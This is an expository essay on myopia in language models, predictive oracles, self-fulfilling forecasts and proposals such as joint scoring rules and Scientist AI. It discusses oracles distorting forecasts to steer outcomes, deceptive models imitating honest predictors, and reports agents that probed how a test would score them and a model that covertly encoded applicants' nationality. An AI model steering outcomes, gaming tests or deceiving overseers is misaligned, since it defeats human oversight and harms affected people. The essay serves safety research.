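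Finding information about a later word in a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a feature as planning only if it both encodes a future token and influences that token. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that as models in three families grew, information compatible with a plan became readable at the line break, but changing that information changed the rhyme only in models of particular sizes and designs.

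This rules out cognitive myopia, but it is much weaker evidence about value myopia. Human poets choose words that lead up to their rhymes, so a model that has guessed "rabbit" can better predict the words a poet would put before it. Planning may therefore improve the model's prediction of every token before the rhyme. Wu and colleagues' comparison comes closer to measuring whether a model sacrifices accuracy on the current token to predict later ones better, but it has no equivalent for models of current size.

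### Why planning a sentence isn't steering the world

A model that prepares for "rabbit" might seem close to one that arranges events to suit itself. Pretraining treats the two very differently, because the text already exists. The average loss over a text of *T* tokens is

𝔼(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T),

where the average runs over texts in the training data. The model's prediction at position 1 has no effect on which token appears at position 2. Each term is smallest when the model gives every token its true frequency in that context. A model with enough capacity therefore has the same best predictions whether training scores it on the next token or on the whole text.

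Evan Murphy and Megan Kinniment, who ran some of the first experiments on myopia in language models, suggested a test based on this. Suppose a common word appears 10,000 times in the training text. It is followed by varied English 9,999 times, and once by a strange symbol and then a long run of the letter "a". A model that gave up accuracy on the next token to make later tokens easier to predict would predict the symbol too often, because the run of "a" is so easy to predict.

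Suppose the model raised the symbol's probability from 0.01% to 10%. Its loss would fall by 6.9 when the symbol appears and rise by about 0.105 when it doesn't. Because the symbol is so rare, the average loss would also rise by about 0.105. The model would gain nothing in return, because the run of "a" would appear exactly as often as before. The merchant's forecaster could make Tuesday easier to predict by forecasting badly on Monday, but a model in pretraining can't make later text easier to predict by predicting badly now.

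When someone uses the model to write, however, each token it produces becomes part of its input for the next, so an unusual choice changes what follows. Pretraining never rewarded the model for this effect. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* compares a consequence-blind model with a counterfactual oracle and with an LCDT agent, which treats other agents' decisions as beyond its influence.

Consequence-blindness still permits a lot of bad behaviour. A model that accurately predicts the words of an ambitious character will write that character's schemes, and someone who acts on them can do harm. As with any other objective, training pressure doesn't determine what the trained model aims at. According to the post, predictive training will probably do better than most objectives in this respect, but this isn't guaranteed.

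### Testing models by what they choose

Murphy and Kinniment's main experiment, in 2022, used versions of GPT-3 and of InstructGPT, a series that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Each prompt offered answers A and B, one harmless and the other toxic or false, and told the model to pick each with equal probability. The idea was that, since the letters themselves are neutral, a model that avoided the toxic answer's letter must be looking ahead to avoid writing the toxic text.

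Over more than 1,000 prompts, three of the four InstructGPT models gave noticeably more weight to the harmless letter. The original GPT-3 models gave the two letters almost equal weight, and so did the InstructGPT models, on average, in control prompts.

Murphy and Kinniment then realised that a myopic model could do the same. The toxic answer is already in the prompt, next to its letter, so a model could learn to avoid letters near toxic text without considering what it would write next. They also found that OpenAI had trained most of these models to imitate human demonstrations and highly rated model answers. They had assumed that OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of whole answers supply the reward.

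A commenter raised a more basic objection. Suppose the prompt describes a conversation in which the AI never says anything offensive. A model that only predicts well will avoid the letter that leads to an insult, because choosing it would make the description less likely to be true, and this behavior looks exactly like steering. Murphy and Kinniment agreed about that prompt and planned a follow-up without such a description, comparing prompts that require only the letter with prompts that require the model to repeat the whole answer. Stronger avoidance in the second group would suggest that the model was taking its later tokens into account. The commenter didn't see why, since a competent model should avoid words that lead to offensive ones however it came to do so.

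Another set of tests asks models directly about patience. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published questions, labeled "myopic reward", that offer a small reward now or a larger one later. One reader cited their results as evidence that RLHF makes models less myopic. Researchers still use the questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) pairs them with one instruction to answer as someone who wants immediate gratification and another to answer as someone who values long-term benefits. A model can be asked to play either part, which shows the test's weakness. The answers describe the character the model is presenting, and a model that predicts text myopically can present a very patient character.

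*Coopshift* (October 2026) measures models' choices in seven games about cooperation. The researchers gave each model the same record of past rounds and changed only what they told it about the future. One prompt said that the current round was the last. The other gave a 99% chance of another round, said that later rounds would reveal the model's actions, and told it to maximise its long-run points. They repeated this with 22 histories and collected 20 choices for each prompt. Compared with the first prompt, the second raised cooperation in some cases and lowered it in others, depending on the game and the version of the model. Because the second prompt sets a long-term goal as well as describing a longer game, the result shows how models follow instructions about the future, but provides little evidence about whether they take the future into account unprompted.

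In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues study the related question of how far strategic considerations explain unsanctioned behaviour. They vary six strategic and six non-strategic features of a situation across 23 models and estimate the effect of each. A test of myopia could use this design to distinguish models that respond to later consequences from models that respond to the wording.

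In November 2023, David Krueger proposed a more direct test, which was to give language models the game from his earlier work on hidden incentives. In that game, cooperating lowers a player's reward now but raises it by more at the next step. But the test was built for learning algorithms, and a finished model needs some way to learn the goal. Explaining the goal in a prompt would make failures hard to interpret, so Krueger preferred to train the model on the game with the discount factor γ set to zero. If the model still learned to cooperate, he would take that as fairly strong evidence that it was malign and would handle it with extreme caution.

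The test could mislead in two ways. A model might cooperate because it is imitating the far-sighted people in its training text, so Krueger suggested moving the test far from anything in that text, perhaps by using an invented language. A malign model might also recognise the game, since the paper describing it is probably in the training data, and play as a myopic model would. He therefore wanted to run the test during pretraining, before a model was capable enough to realise what was happening.

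### When the model's own words count

The argument for consequence-blindness assumes that the model has no influence on its training text. That was nearly true of the earliest language models. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* predicted that it would become less true as language models wrote more of the text online. The post is an example of such text, since its author says GPT-4 wrote most of it.

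Suppose people use some phrase in a fraction *h* of the places where it would fit, and the current model uses it in a fraction *q*. If a share *s* of the next model's training text comes from the current one, an accurate successor will use the phrase in a fraction

(1 − *s*)*h* + *sq*.

Over many generations, the fraction moves towards *h* as long as *s* is below 1 and people's habits stay the same. If models write all the text, *s* is 1 and the fraction stays at *q*, whatever *q* was. Accuracy then no longer picks out one answer, which is the same difficulty that self-confirming forecasts caused for oracles. People's habits will probably also change if they read a lot of model-written text.

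The next model still can't change its own training text while it trains. The worry is that it may treat its predictions as linked to that text. If a model recognises that a passage comes from a system like itself, it has to predict what it would write, and it isn't clear what a good predictor should output. The post's author reported that larger models often notice they are generating text, because generated text drifts away from what people write. A sceptical reader doubted that a model would notice this without prompting and asked for a reproducible demonstration.

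Developers could filter model-written text out of the training data. But a model trained only on human writing may still drift into unfamiliar text as it generates, and draw inferences from that. Developers could instead add text that shows language models behaving well, to shape the model's predictions about systems like itself. The model might then infer that it differs from the models described in that text.

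Reinforcement learning ends consequence-blindness more directly, and developers now routinely apply it after pretraining. The model writes a whole answer, the answer receives a reward, and training makes every token in a well-rewarded answer more likely. Suppose people begin their replies to some question with "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20% of the time. Suppose also that replies beginning with "Yes" earn an average reward of 0.4, while those beginning with "No" earn 0.9.

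| | Share of replies that begin with "No" | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy under pretraining | 20% | 0.5 |
| Best policy under reinforcement learning | 100% | 0.9 |

The second policy predicts what people say poorly. It begins with "No" because of what comes afterwards, and training rewards it for that. (In practice, developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its pretrained predictions, which would leave it somewhere between the two policies.) In Oesterheld's toy model, the equivalent change is to feed *g*₂ the prediction from *g*₁ instead of the true *z*₁. Errors on *z*₂ can then train *f* to make the output of *g*₁ useful for predicting *z*₂, unless a stop-gradient prevents it.

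Some people who discussed Murphy and Kinniment's work doubted that this marks a deep change. One argued that a pretrained model already computes a lot about later text, and that reinforcement learning mostly finds and uses those predictions. Another pointed out that a simple search for the continuation with the highest total probability would remove most of the short-sightedness within a sentence, and found it hard to believe that such a search would make a model dangerous.

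That seems right for a sentence. It is less reassuring for an agent that works on a computer for hours in a single episode, because its early outputs determine which files exist, what other programs return and what people reply. Reinforcement learning that scores the final result gives credit for all these effects, including the ones its developers never thought about.

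## Conditioning predictive models after 2022

People can use a pretrained language model for tasks by giving it the beginning of a document and having it predict the rest. Two posts from 2022, *Simulators* and *Conditioning Generative Models*, drew safety researchers' attention to this approach. On this view, the model needs no aims of its own, and the prompt determines whose words it predicts.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a January 2023 post by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, treats predictive models as a kind of oracle. This raises two older questions again: which world the system predicts and how far ahead it looks.

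### Three things the training data leave open

Suppose the merchant's forecaster learns only from old market records. Its own forecasts didn't affect those records, so it can't learn from them whether to account for a forecast's effects. Forecasters that would treat those effects very differently therefore get the same training score. Rubi and Johannes sort the possibilities along three axes.

| Question | One possibility | The other |
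|---|---|---|
| Which world does it predict? | Factual: the real one, where people read the forecast | Counterfactual: one the forecast doesn't influence |
| Which forecasts does it try to get right? | Myopic: only the present one | Non-myopic: all the forecasts it will make |
| Which links to the world does it consider? | Causal: only what its forecast brings about | Acausal: also what its choice implies about similar systems |

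They would most like a consequence-blind oracle, which ignores both kinds of link. They equate this with LCDT, under which an agent acts as if it cannot influence other agents' decisions.

A counterfactual oracle isn't necessarily consequence-blind. A person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman knows the fight is fictional but may still choose an answer to impress friends. Likewise, an oracle could describe a world where nobody reads its answer, but choose the description for its effect on real readers. If its objective includes doing well on later forecasts, it might distort the description so that people ask it easier questions. People couldn't check the description, because the world it describes never existed.

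Non-myopic oracles can also have opposite incentives after identical training. An oracle that maximises total accuracy benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises total error does best if people stop asking questions.

The third axis matters because acausal reasoning can undo myopia. A myopic oracle might give a slightly worse answer today to help later copies of itself, because the copies all reason alike and its own sacrifice implies that earlier copies made sacrifices that help it now. The agents with the button refrained from pressing it for the same reason. Training on historical data doesn't reward such a sacrifice, so an acausal oracle behaves just like a causal one during training.

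Rubi and Johannes thought myopia was probably necessary for a safe oracle and might be nearly sufficient. They thought training could plausibly produce it by default, but knew of no way to make it more likely or to test for it.

### Predicting what a camera would show

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues, including Hudson and Treutlein, worked out how people might use a predictor if they had one. They picture the model as predicting the output of a camera. For a language model, the "camera" is the process that turns events into training text, in which people write things, websites publish them, and developers collect and filter the pages. To predict the text well, the model has to infer what is happening in the world behind it.

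When users condition the model on an observation, the model first infers which states of the world could have produced it. If the observation is that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the model infers that the treasure is already there today. The inference also depends on the model's other information. If the observation is that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while a model with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake as a possible cause.

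Users can condition the model only on what a camera shows. They can ask what follows if the camera shows a diamond in a vault, but a thief may have put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. For the same reason, it would be dangerous to use the model to plan by choosing whichever action it predicts will lead to footage of happy people.

The proposal assumes that the model chooses each output to be the best prediction on its own, and never worsens an early output to make later ones easier to predict. A model like this wouldn't turn the world into a computer to improve its predictions. It might still describe such a plan if it were predicting an agent that had one.

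Hubinger and colleagues therefore want users to ask for the work of capable people, for example alignment research. When they gave a version of GPT-3.5 only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was no single solution. When the title also attributed the document to ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model began a report and wrote that it contained a solution. This shows how much a prompt can change what a model attempts, but it isn't evidence that the model could solve the problem. OpenAI had also already fine-tuned this model, so it wasn't purely a pretrained predictor.

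### When an AI is the likeliest author

The better the work a prompt describes, the less likely it is that a person wrote it. A record of an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. If a prompt describes a remarkable piece of research, a good predictive model may assign a high probability to an AI author and output what that AI would write.

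An example with invented numbers shows how this could become dangerous. Suppose the model estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance that people will publish a complete alignment solution within a year, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hostile AI already exists and would publish a fake one to manipulate readers. If the prompt says that a solution has appeared, a hostile AI is ten times as likely as people to have written it. The model then has about a 91% chance of imitating a hostile AI, even though developers trained it only to predict.

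This matters even if the model isn't brilliant. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher doing their best to say what a malign superintelligence would say, and it would be unwise to follow that researcher's advice.

Users could add observations to the prompt that make advanced AI less likely, such as a disaster at chip factories. One suggested prompt describes a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves some safety researchers alive to continue working. However, a hidden AI could fake reports of any of these events. The model's initial probability that such an AI already exists therefore limits how improbable the described events can safely be, however the user words the prompt.

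They considered other ways to stay above this limit:

- Training only on older text lowers the initial probability, but gives up useful data.
- Short, separate runs each ask for something less surprising. If each run independently has a 1% chance of imitating a hostile AI, though, 100 runs will on average include one that does.
- Feeding each answer into the next prompt makes matters worse, because a year of research appearing overnight is even less plausible than a year of research appearing in a year.

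Even careful conditioning can't safely produce work beyond what some group of people could do. Hubinger and colleagues put that limit at roughly what highly capable people could achieve in about five years under perfect conditions. They hoped this would be enough to help align the next, more capable systems.

### Erasure in a prompt

A second danger would remain even if no hostile AI existed. People act on forecasts, and a model that accounts for this may predict a world that contains its own output. To avoid this, a prompt could describe a world in which everyone ignores predictive models. But people have little reason to ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something strange, such as an AI takeover, had happened there.

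Hubinger and colleagues suggest a less surprising version, which they relate to Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle.

1. The users commit to ignoring the model's output whenever a random number generator produces a particular number.
2. The model learns of this commitment.
3. The users prompt the model with the observation that the generator has produced that number.
4. The model predicts what would follow in a world where nobody reads its output.

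The users can read the answer, since the erasure only has to happen in the world the model is predicting.

The probability of an erasure doesn't affect which answer is best under Armstrong and O'Rorke's reward formula, but it matters in a prompt, because the prompt contains only a report of the draw and the model has to infer what caused it. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hostile AI controls the generator and always produces the erasure number. If an honest generator would produce that number once in 1,000 draws, seeing it raises the chance of a hostile AI to about 9%. More frequent erasures would reduce this effect. At one draw in two, the probability would only double, to about 1 in 5,000, but the model would then have to believe that people were willing to ignore half of its answers.

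People in the predicted world might also suspect that they are being simulated, because they would see a very unlikely number come up, as it would if someone were simulating them to get an unread forecast. They might then change their behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues consider other predictors a more serious problem. Return to the company that earns 6 if nobody publishes a forecast and 4.2 + 0.6*x* after a forecast of *x*. Suppose two firms each have a counterfactual oracle. The first assumes that nobody will see its own answer, *a*, but that investors will see the second's answer, *b*. The second makes the opposite assumption. Their best answers are

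*a* = 4.2 + 0.6*b* and *b* = 4.2 + 0.6*a*.

The only solution is *a* = *b* = 10.5. This is the self-confirming forecast that erasure was supposed to avoid, and each oracle reaches it by correctly assuming that its own answer stays hidden. Rubi and Johannes describe the same situation with oracles at OpenAI and DeepMind that both forecast semiconductor prices.

Having each oracle predict a world in which it doesn't exist at all may not be safer if other oracles still exist there. With only one oracle, the answer for this company would be 6. With two, each expects the other to publish 6 and answers 7.8. With three, the answer is 8.88, and adding more oracles brings it closer to 10.5. Even a single oracle may face this problem, because people in a world without it would want its answer and might build a replacement.

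Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the missing oracle with one that gives a fixed forecast. If that forecast is 5, the company earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.2, and 7.2 is the only correct answer. This avoids the circular reasoning as long as no other oracle is available. Someone still has to choose the fixed forecast, and the oracle must not be able to influence that choice.

Hubinger and colleagues concluded that users would probably have to condition on a world with no powerful AI systems. Rubi and Johannes reached a similar conclusion, and added that nobody knew how to train an oracle to predict such a world. Predicting such a world would also be useless for some questions, because researchers in a world without AI might write good alignment research but couldn't say much about how to delay the deployment of a powerful AI.

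### Steering within a single forecast

Myopia doesn't solve this problem, because a forecast can influence the very event it describes. Suppose an oracle has to forecast whether A or B will happen, and two forecasts would each come true if people read them. One gives A an 80% chance and B 20%. The other gives A 30% and B 70%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the oracle's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the event that happened. The expected scores are

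0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50 and 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ −0.61.

Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a myopic oracle that maximises its expected score publishes the first because it makes the outcome more predictable. If a 99% forecast of A were also self-fulfilling, its expected score would be about −0.06, and the oracle would publish that instead. None of these choices depends on a later question or reward.

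The logarithmic rule is a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't guarantee honesty here because the forecast affects the outcome, so the oracle can improve its score by making the world more predictable. Hubinger and colleagues point out that predictable worlds can be terrible, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

An oracle might instead report the probabilities it believes without trying to maximise its score. The two policies would earn the same score on historical data. An oracle that reports its beliefs has no preference between the 80% and 30% forecasts, although something still has to determine which one it gives. Rubi and Johannes think training could favour reporting beliefs because it is simpler. Both kinds of oracle must estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser must then also work out what to report.

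Readers' reactions give some protection, because people won't knowingly follow a forecast into disaster. But they can't always tell what their actions will lead to, and each person may have a good reason to contribute to an outcome nobody wants, as shareholders do when they sell on a forecast of falling prices.

### Two forecasters scored against each other

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, tries to remove the incentive to steer outcomes without hiding the forecast from anyone. In one of his examples, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. For these patients, a predictor that maximises its score predicts exactly 70%, because that is the closest it can come to the true 90% without triggering the care that would make the prediction wrong.

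The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each choice it might make. Each forecast assumes a particular choice, so it no longer affects the outcome it describes, but the pair still affects which choice the hospital makes. The honest forecasts are that 90% of patients would die without extra care and 20% with it. They lead the hospital to provide the care, and the predictor's expected score is −0.50. If the predictor falsely claims that 95% would die with extra care, the hospital withholds it, so the false forecast is never tested. The expected score then rises to −0.33, because an outcome with a 90% chance is easier to predict than one with a 20% chance.

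Othman and Sandholm had proved in 2010 that this problem is general for a single predictor. If a decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that they end up with the option they would really prefer. A scoring rule could instead reward predictors for good outcomes, but someone would have to specify how good every outcome is.

Hudson uses two or more predictors and subtracts the others' average score from each one's own. For *n* predictors and a chosen action *a*, predictor *i* receives

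*S*ᵢ = *s*(*p*ᵢ,ₐ, *q*ₐ) − [the sum of *s*(*p*ⱼ,ₐ, *q*ₐ) over the other predictors] / (*n* − 1).

Here *s* is an ordinary proper scoring rule, *p*ᵢ,ₐ is the predictor's forecast for that action, and *q*ₐ is the true distribution of outcomes. The decision maker compares the most favourable forecast for each action and picks the action with the best one.

Suppose the hospital has two predictors.

| What they claim about extra care | Hospital's choice | First predictor's score | Second predictor's score |
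|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 20% will die | Care | 0 | 0 |
| First says 95%, second says 20% | Care | −1.91 | 1.91 |
| Both say 95% | No care | 0 | 0 |

If both predictors lie, either one can gain 1.91 by telling the truth, because its forecast of 20% makes the hospital choose care and exposes the other's error. If both tell the truth, neither gains by lying. A predictor also no longer gains by steering the hospital towards an easier case, because that raises both predictors' ordinary scores and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

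The main theorem is that with two or more predictors, honest reporting by all of them is an equilibrium, meaning that none can raise its expected score by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action they would take if they knew the truth, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for other actions can still be wrong if the errors don't change the decision. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes, actions and predictors alike, only rules of this form can provide the incentive. Other ways of scoring competing predictors are therefore unlikely to produce honesty by accident.

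The theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities and that the decision maker will follow the rule when the predictors disagree, even if that means relying only on the more optimistic forecast. Hudson proves a similar result for a rule that averages two predictors' forecasts, provided the decision maker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition.

The listed actions must also be detailed enough. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor can still influence what they order. Listing every dish at every restaurant creates many options, but the diner can narrow the list by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which takes only ten comparisons for 1,024 options.

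Hudson tested the method with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, whose true probabilities came from a randomly initialised neural network. He let the training gradient pass through the forecast's effect on the decision, so that ordinary training would reward steering. Under ordinary training, the model became better at predicting the outcomes of the actions it led the decision maker to choose. Its accuracy across all actions first improved and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving earlier. Models trained with relative scores became more accurate across all actions and led to better decisions.

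In a second experiment, Hudson began with models that had already learned to steer. He produced two slightly different forecasts from the same model by randomly disabling parts of the network, then scored them relative to each other. Relative scoring removed the steering faster and more completely than just blocking the gradient that rewarded it. Disabling parts of the network also gave the two predictors somewhat different information. They didn't become dishonest, though Hudson thinks the case of unequal information needs more theory.

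These results support the method in a world small enough for the experimenter to compute every true probability. Unlike erasure, the method gives people forecasts of what will happen when they act on the answer. It also removes the reward for making the next question easier, since an easier question helps both predictors. But it works by changing what earns a score, so it can't guarantee honesty from a system that scores well in training to serve another goal.

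### Is prediction an easy goal to learn?

Hubinger and colleagues thought prediction was the easiest goal to instil in a capable model. An honest predictor and a deceptive model that imitates one both need a good model of the world, but they differ in the goal they add to it. Given that world model, "predict the next observation" takes little further description, whereas "satisfy human preferences" requires the model to pick out what people want. If training tends to find simpler solutions, an honest predictor can compete with a deceptive model that has a very simple long-term goal.

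They also argued that far-sightedness would be an extra step, because next-token training doesn't directly reward a model for caring about the future. A deceptive model must care about the future and also understand its own situation, which helps only slightly with predicting text. Developers might therefore have a longer period in which the model is capable but can't yet deceive them.

Part of the argument is less secure because a model must be able to reason about long-term plans to predict people. Training could adapt that ability for the model's own planning instead of developing it from scratch.

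The model also has to represent what its camera is. The simplest representation may be "whatever process could have produced this data", which includes simulations run by a future AI. Such an AI could influence the model's predictions by running many simulations of the model and changing what happens in them. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture, and they don't think prompts can prevent it, because a simulation can contain any observation a prompt describes. They would prefer a model that predicts one physical data-collection process, but singling out that process takes a longer description, which weakens the simplicity argument. They suggest collecting the training data in as simple a way as possible.

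No experiment has measured how these goals compare in complexity inside a large model. The argument gives a reason to prefer prediction over vaguer goals, but it can't show that any particular model is a predictor.

### Does a fine-tuned model remain a predictor?

Most people use models that developers have trained further after pretraining. Hubinger and colleagues define the RLHF conditioning hypothesis as the claim that a model remains a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which only changes what the model is conditioned on. The model would then always behave as if its prompt included some extra observation. If the hypothesis is false, RLHF may instead produce an agent that tries to get a high reward, and careful prompting would no longer make it safe.

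There is a mathematical case for the hypothesis. Many developers add a penalty, called a KL penalty, for moving too far from the pretrained model's probabilities. Korbak and colleagues showed in 2022 that the ideal result of such training is equivalent to updating the pretrained model on new evidence. If π₀(*x*) is the pretrained probability of a reply *x*, *r*(*x*) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best new probability is

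π(*x*) ∝ π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β).

For example, people might answer a question "Yes" 80% of the time, while "Yes" earns a reward of 0.4 and "No" earns 0.9. With β at 0.5, the share of "No" replies rises from 20% to about 40%. With β at 0.1, it rises to about 97%, and it approaches 100% as β approaches zero.

According to the formula, two replies with equal rewards should keep their original ratio. If people use one greeting twice as often as another and both earn the same reward, a fine-tuned model should also use it twice as often. In practice, fine-tuned models often give a few rewarded replies and rarely give others that would earn just as much, which researchers call mode collapse. Hubinger and colleagues see this as evidence that real training departs from the ideal, though they don't consider mode collapse dangerous in itself. It could even help, because a model with a narrower range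 of replies is less likely to write things that no person would.

Even a perfect update would not determine what the model had been conditioned on, because a reward for helpfulness is consistent with both "this is a helpful assistant" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Training might also keep only the part of the model that works out how a helpful agent pursues its goals, and discard the rest of what it needs to predict such an agent. Hubinger and colleagues therefore called the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

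"Conditioning Predictive Models" was written in early 2023, when it was reasonable to assume that pretraining used most of the computing power and that fine-tuning mainly brought out abilities a model already had. Developers of frontier models have since used much more reinforcement learning on hard problems and long computer tasks, where the reward depends on whether the model succeeds. This makes the hypothesis harder to rely on, because such training also rewards a model for the effects of its outputs.

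Bengio and colleagues argue that human feedback already has this effect, because it rewards outputs for how they influence the people who judge them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* similarly says that training models to please amounts to training them to "care" about the consequences of what they write. LawZero is the nonprofit developing a rival design. These are arguments about what training encourages, not measurements of what models have learned.

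The behaviour of recent agents gives some evidence about the hypothesis. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for information about how an automated test would score them, and in the earlier loan experiment a model hid applicants' nationality in its tone to improve its later decisions. Neither resembles the careful human professional that Hubinger and colleagues wanted users to condition on. A defender of the hypothesis could say that the models were predicting AIs that do whatever earns a passing score. Behaviour alone may not rule that out, but it would not be reassuring, because careful conditioning was meant to avoid predicting unsafe AIs. Developers would need separate evidence that a model is still a predictor after a lot of outcome-based training.

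### Scientist AI: a predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio's group would keep this kind of reward out of the predictor's training altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares Scientist AI to a pretrained language model in that neither acts to bring about a preferred state of the world. But Scientist AI is supposed to model the world itself, while a language model models what people write about it. The design limits Scientist AI's goals and restricts its actions to calculating probabilities for answers.

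In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe how training could make this distinction. A program first labels each piece of training text. If someone writes on a web page that a medicine works, the dataset records "this author wrote that the medicine works". "The medicine works" becomes a separate statement that may be true or false and helps explain why the author wrote it. Only direct measurements, completed calculations and proofs enter the dataset as facts. The Predictor then estimates the probability of any statement given all this evidence.

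Users could then ask whether the medicine works, whereas a language model would only predict what someone would say about it. In the vault example, they could ask about the diamond itself, while under Hubinger and colleagues' approach they could ask only what the camera shows. But most training text would consist of claims, with few confirmed facts. The design assumes that true statements will usually explain the claims best, and that what the Predictor learns about facts in science will carry over to less formal subjects. Bengio and colleagues say these assumptions need empirical testing. They specify what the labelling program must do but don't provide a finished one.

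In consequence-invariant training, the Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and neither its updates nor the choice between its saved versions may depend on what happened after someone used its predictions. Developers must not keep the version whose forecasts turned out best in use, because that would favour forecasts that made themselves come true. Krueger and colleagues' experiments with competing learners suggest that this precaution is important. Developers may later add the outcomes to the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

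This approach handles self-fulfilling forecasts differently from erasure. The Predictor estimates what would happen if the system published a particular answer, and treats that answer as set from outside. When a trusted forecaster predicts a company's collapse, the forecast makes shareholders sell, but it is also evidence that the forecaster has seen a problem at the company. Setting the forecast from outside keeps its effect on shareholders and removes the inference about the company. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that treating a report as set from outside differs from treating it as evidence only if the Predictor models the process that produces its own reports. If someone gives it hypothetical reports instead, both methods produce the same result.

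For the company in the earlier example, the Predictor can predict that publishing a forecast of *x* leads to earnings of 4.2 + 0.6*x*. This gives a definite answer for every *x* without requiring the Predictor to find a forecast that comes true. A separate program, the Scaffold, chooses what to publish. It could calculate that 10.5 is the only consistent forecast. Where several are consistent, such as the 80% and 30% forecasts of A, it has to choose between them by written rules. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* observes that this design moves the problem of multiple consistent forecasts from the Predictor to the Scaffold. People can audit the Scaffold's rules, but they still have to decide what those rules should be.

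Bengio and colleagues describe earlier oracle research as mostly trying to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They say they took inspiration for their design from a 2017 proposal by Babcock and colleagues for disconnecting a system through counterfactuals. But they consider it more fundamental to train the AI "within the box", so that it is unlikely to develop preferences in the first place.

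Their safety argument doesn't assume that training produces a perfect Predictor. It groups possible Predictors by how far they depart from the correct probabilities, and compares only those with a similar training loss. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any such group before training, and let *C* be the most that training can multiply that share. Then, at every stage of training,

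*P*(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied that share by at most 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *C* or *R* for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because a complex, harmful plan needs many coordinated errors. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences.

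That reasoning applies most clearly to harms that require a long series of false answers. The Scaffold checks each proposed output by having the Predictor estimate the probability that the output will cause a specified harm, so a dangerous Predictor would have to keep giving falsely low estimates. The argument doesn't cover non-deceptive errors or people who deliberately misuse accurate predictions. It is also weaker if some ordinary feature of training favours deceptive Predictors, because *C* could then be large even though no reward depends on consequences.

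LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the framework a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI. Introducing a 2026 interview with Bengio, Wiblin reports that critics think the approach may be less technically sound in practice than on paper, and may arrive too late because frontier systems are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Wiblin also says Bengio now believes developers can turn the Predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, which would answer the objection that customers want agents. However, the 2026 safety proof doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor.

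The proof also covers only a single Predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave for future work whether the guarantee still holds when several Predictors interact, as they might if competing firms each used one to forecast the same market.
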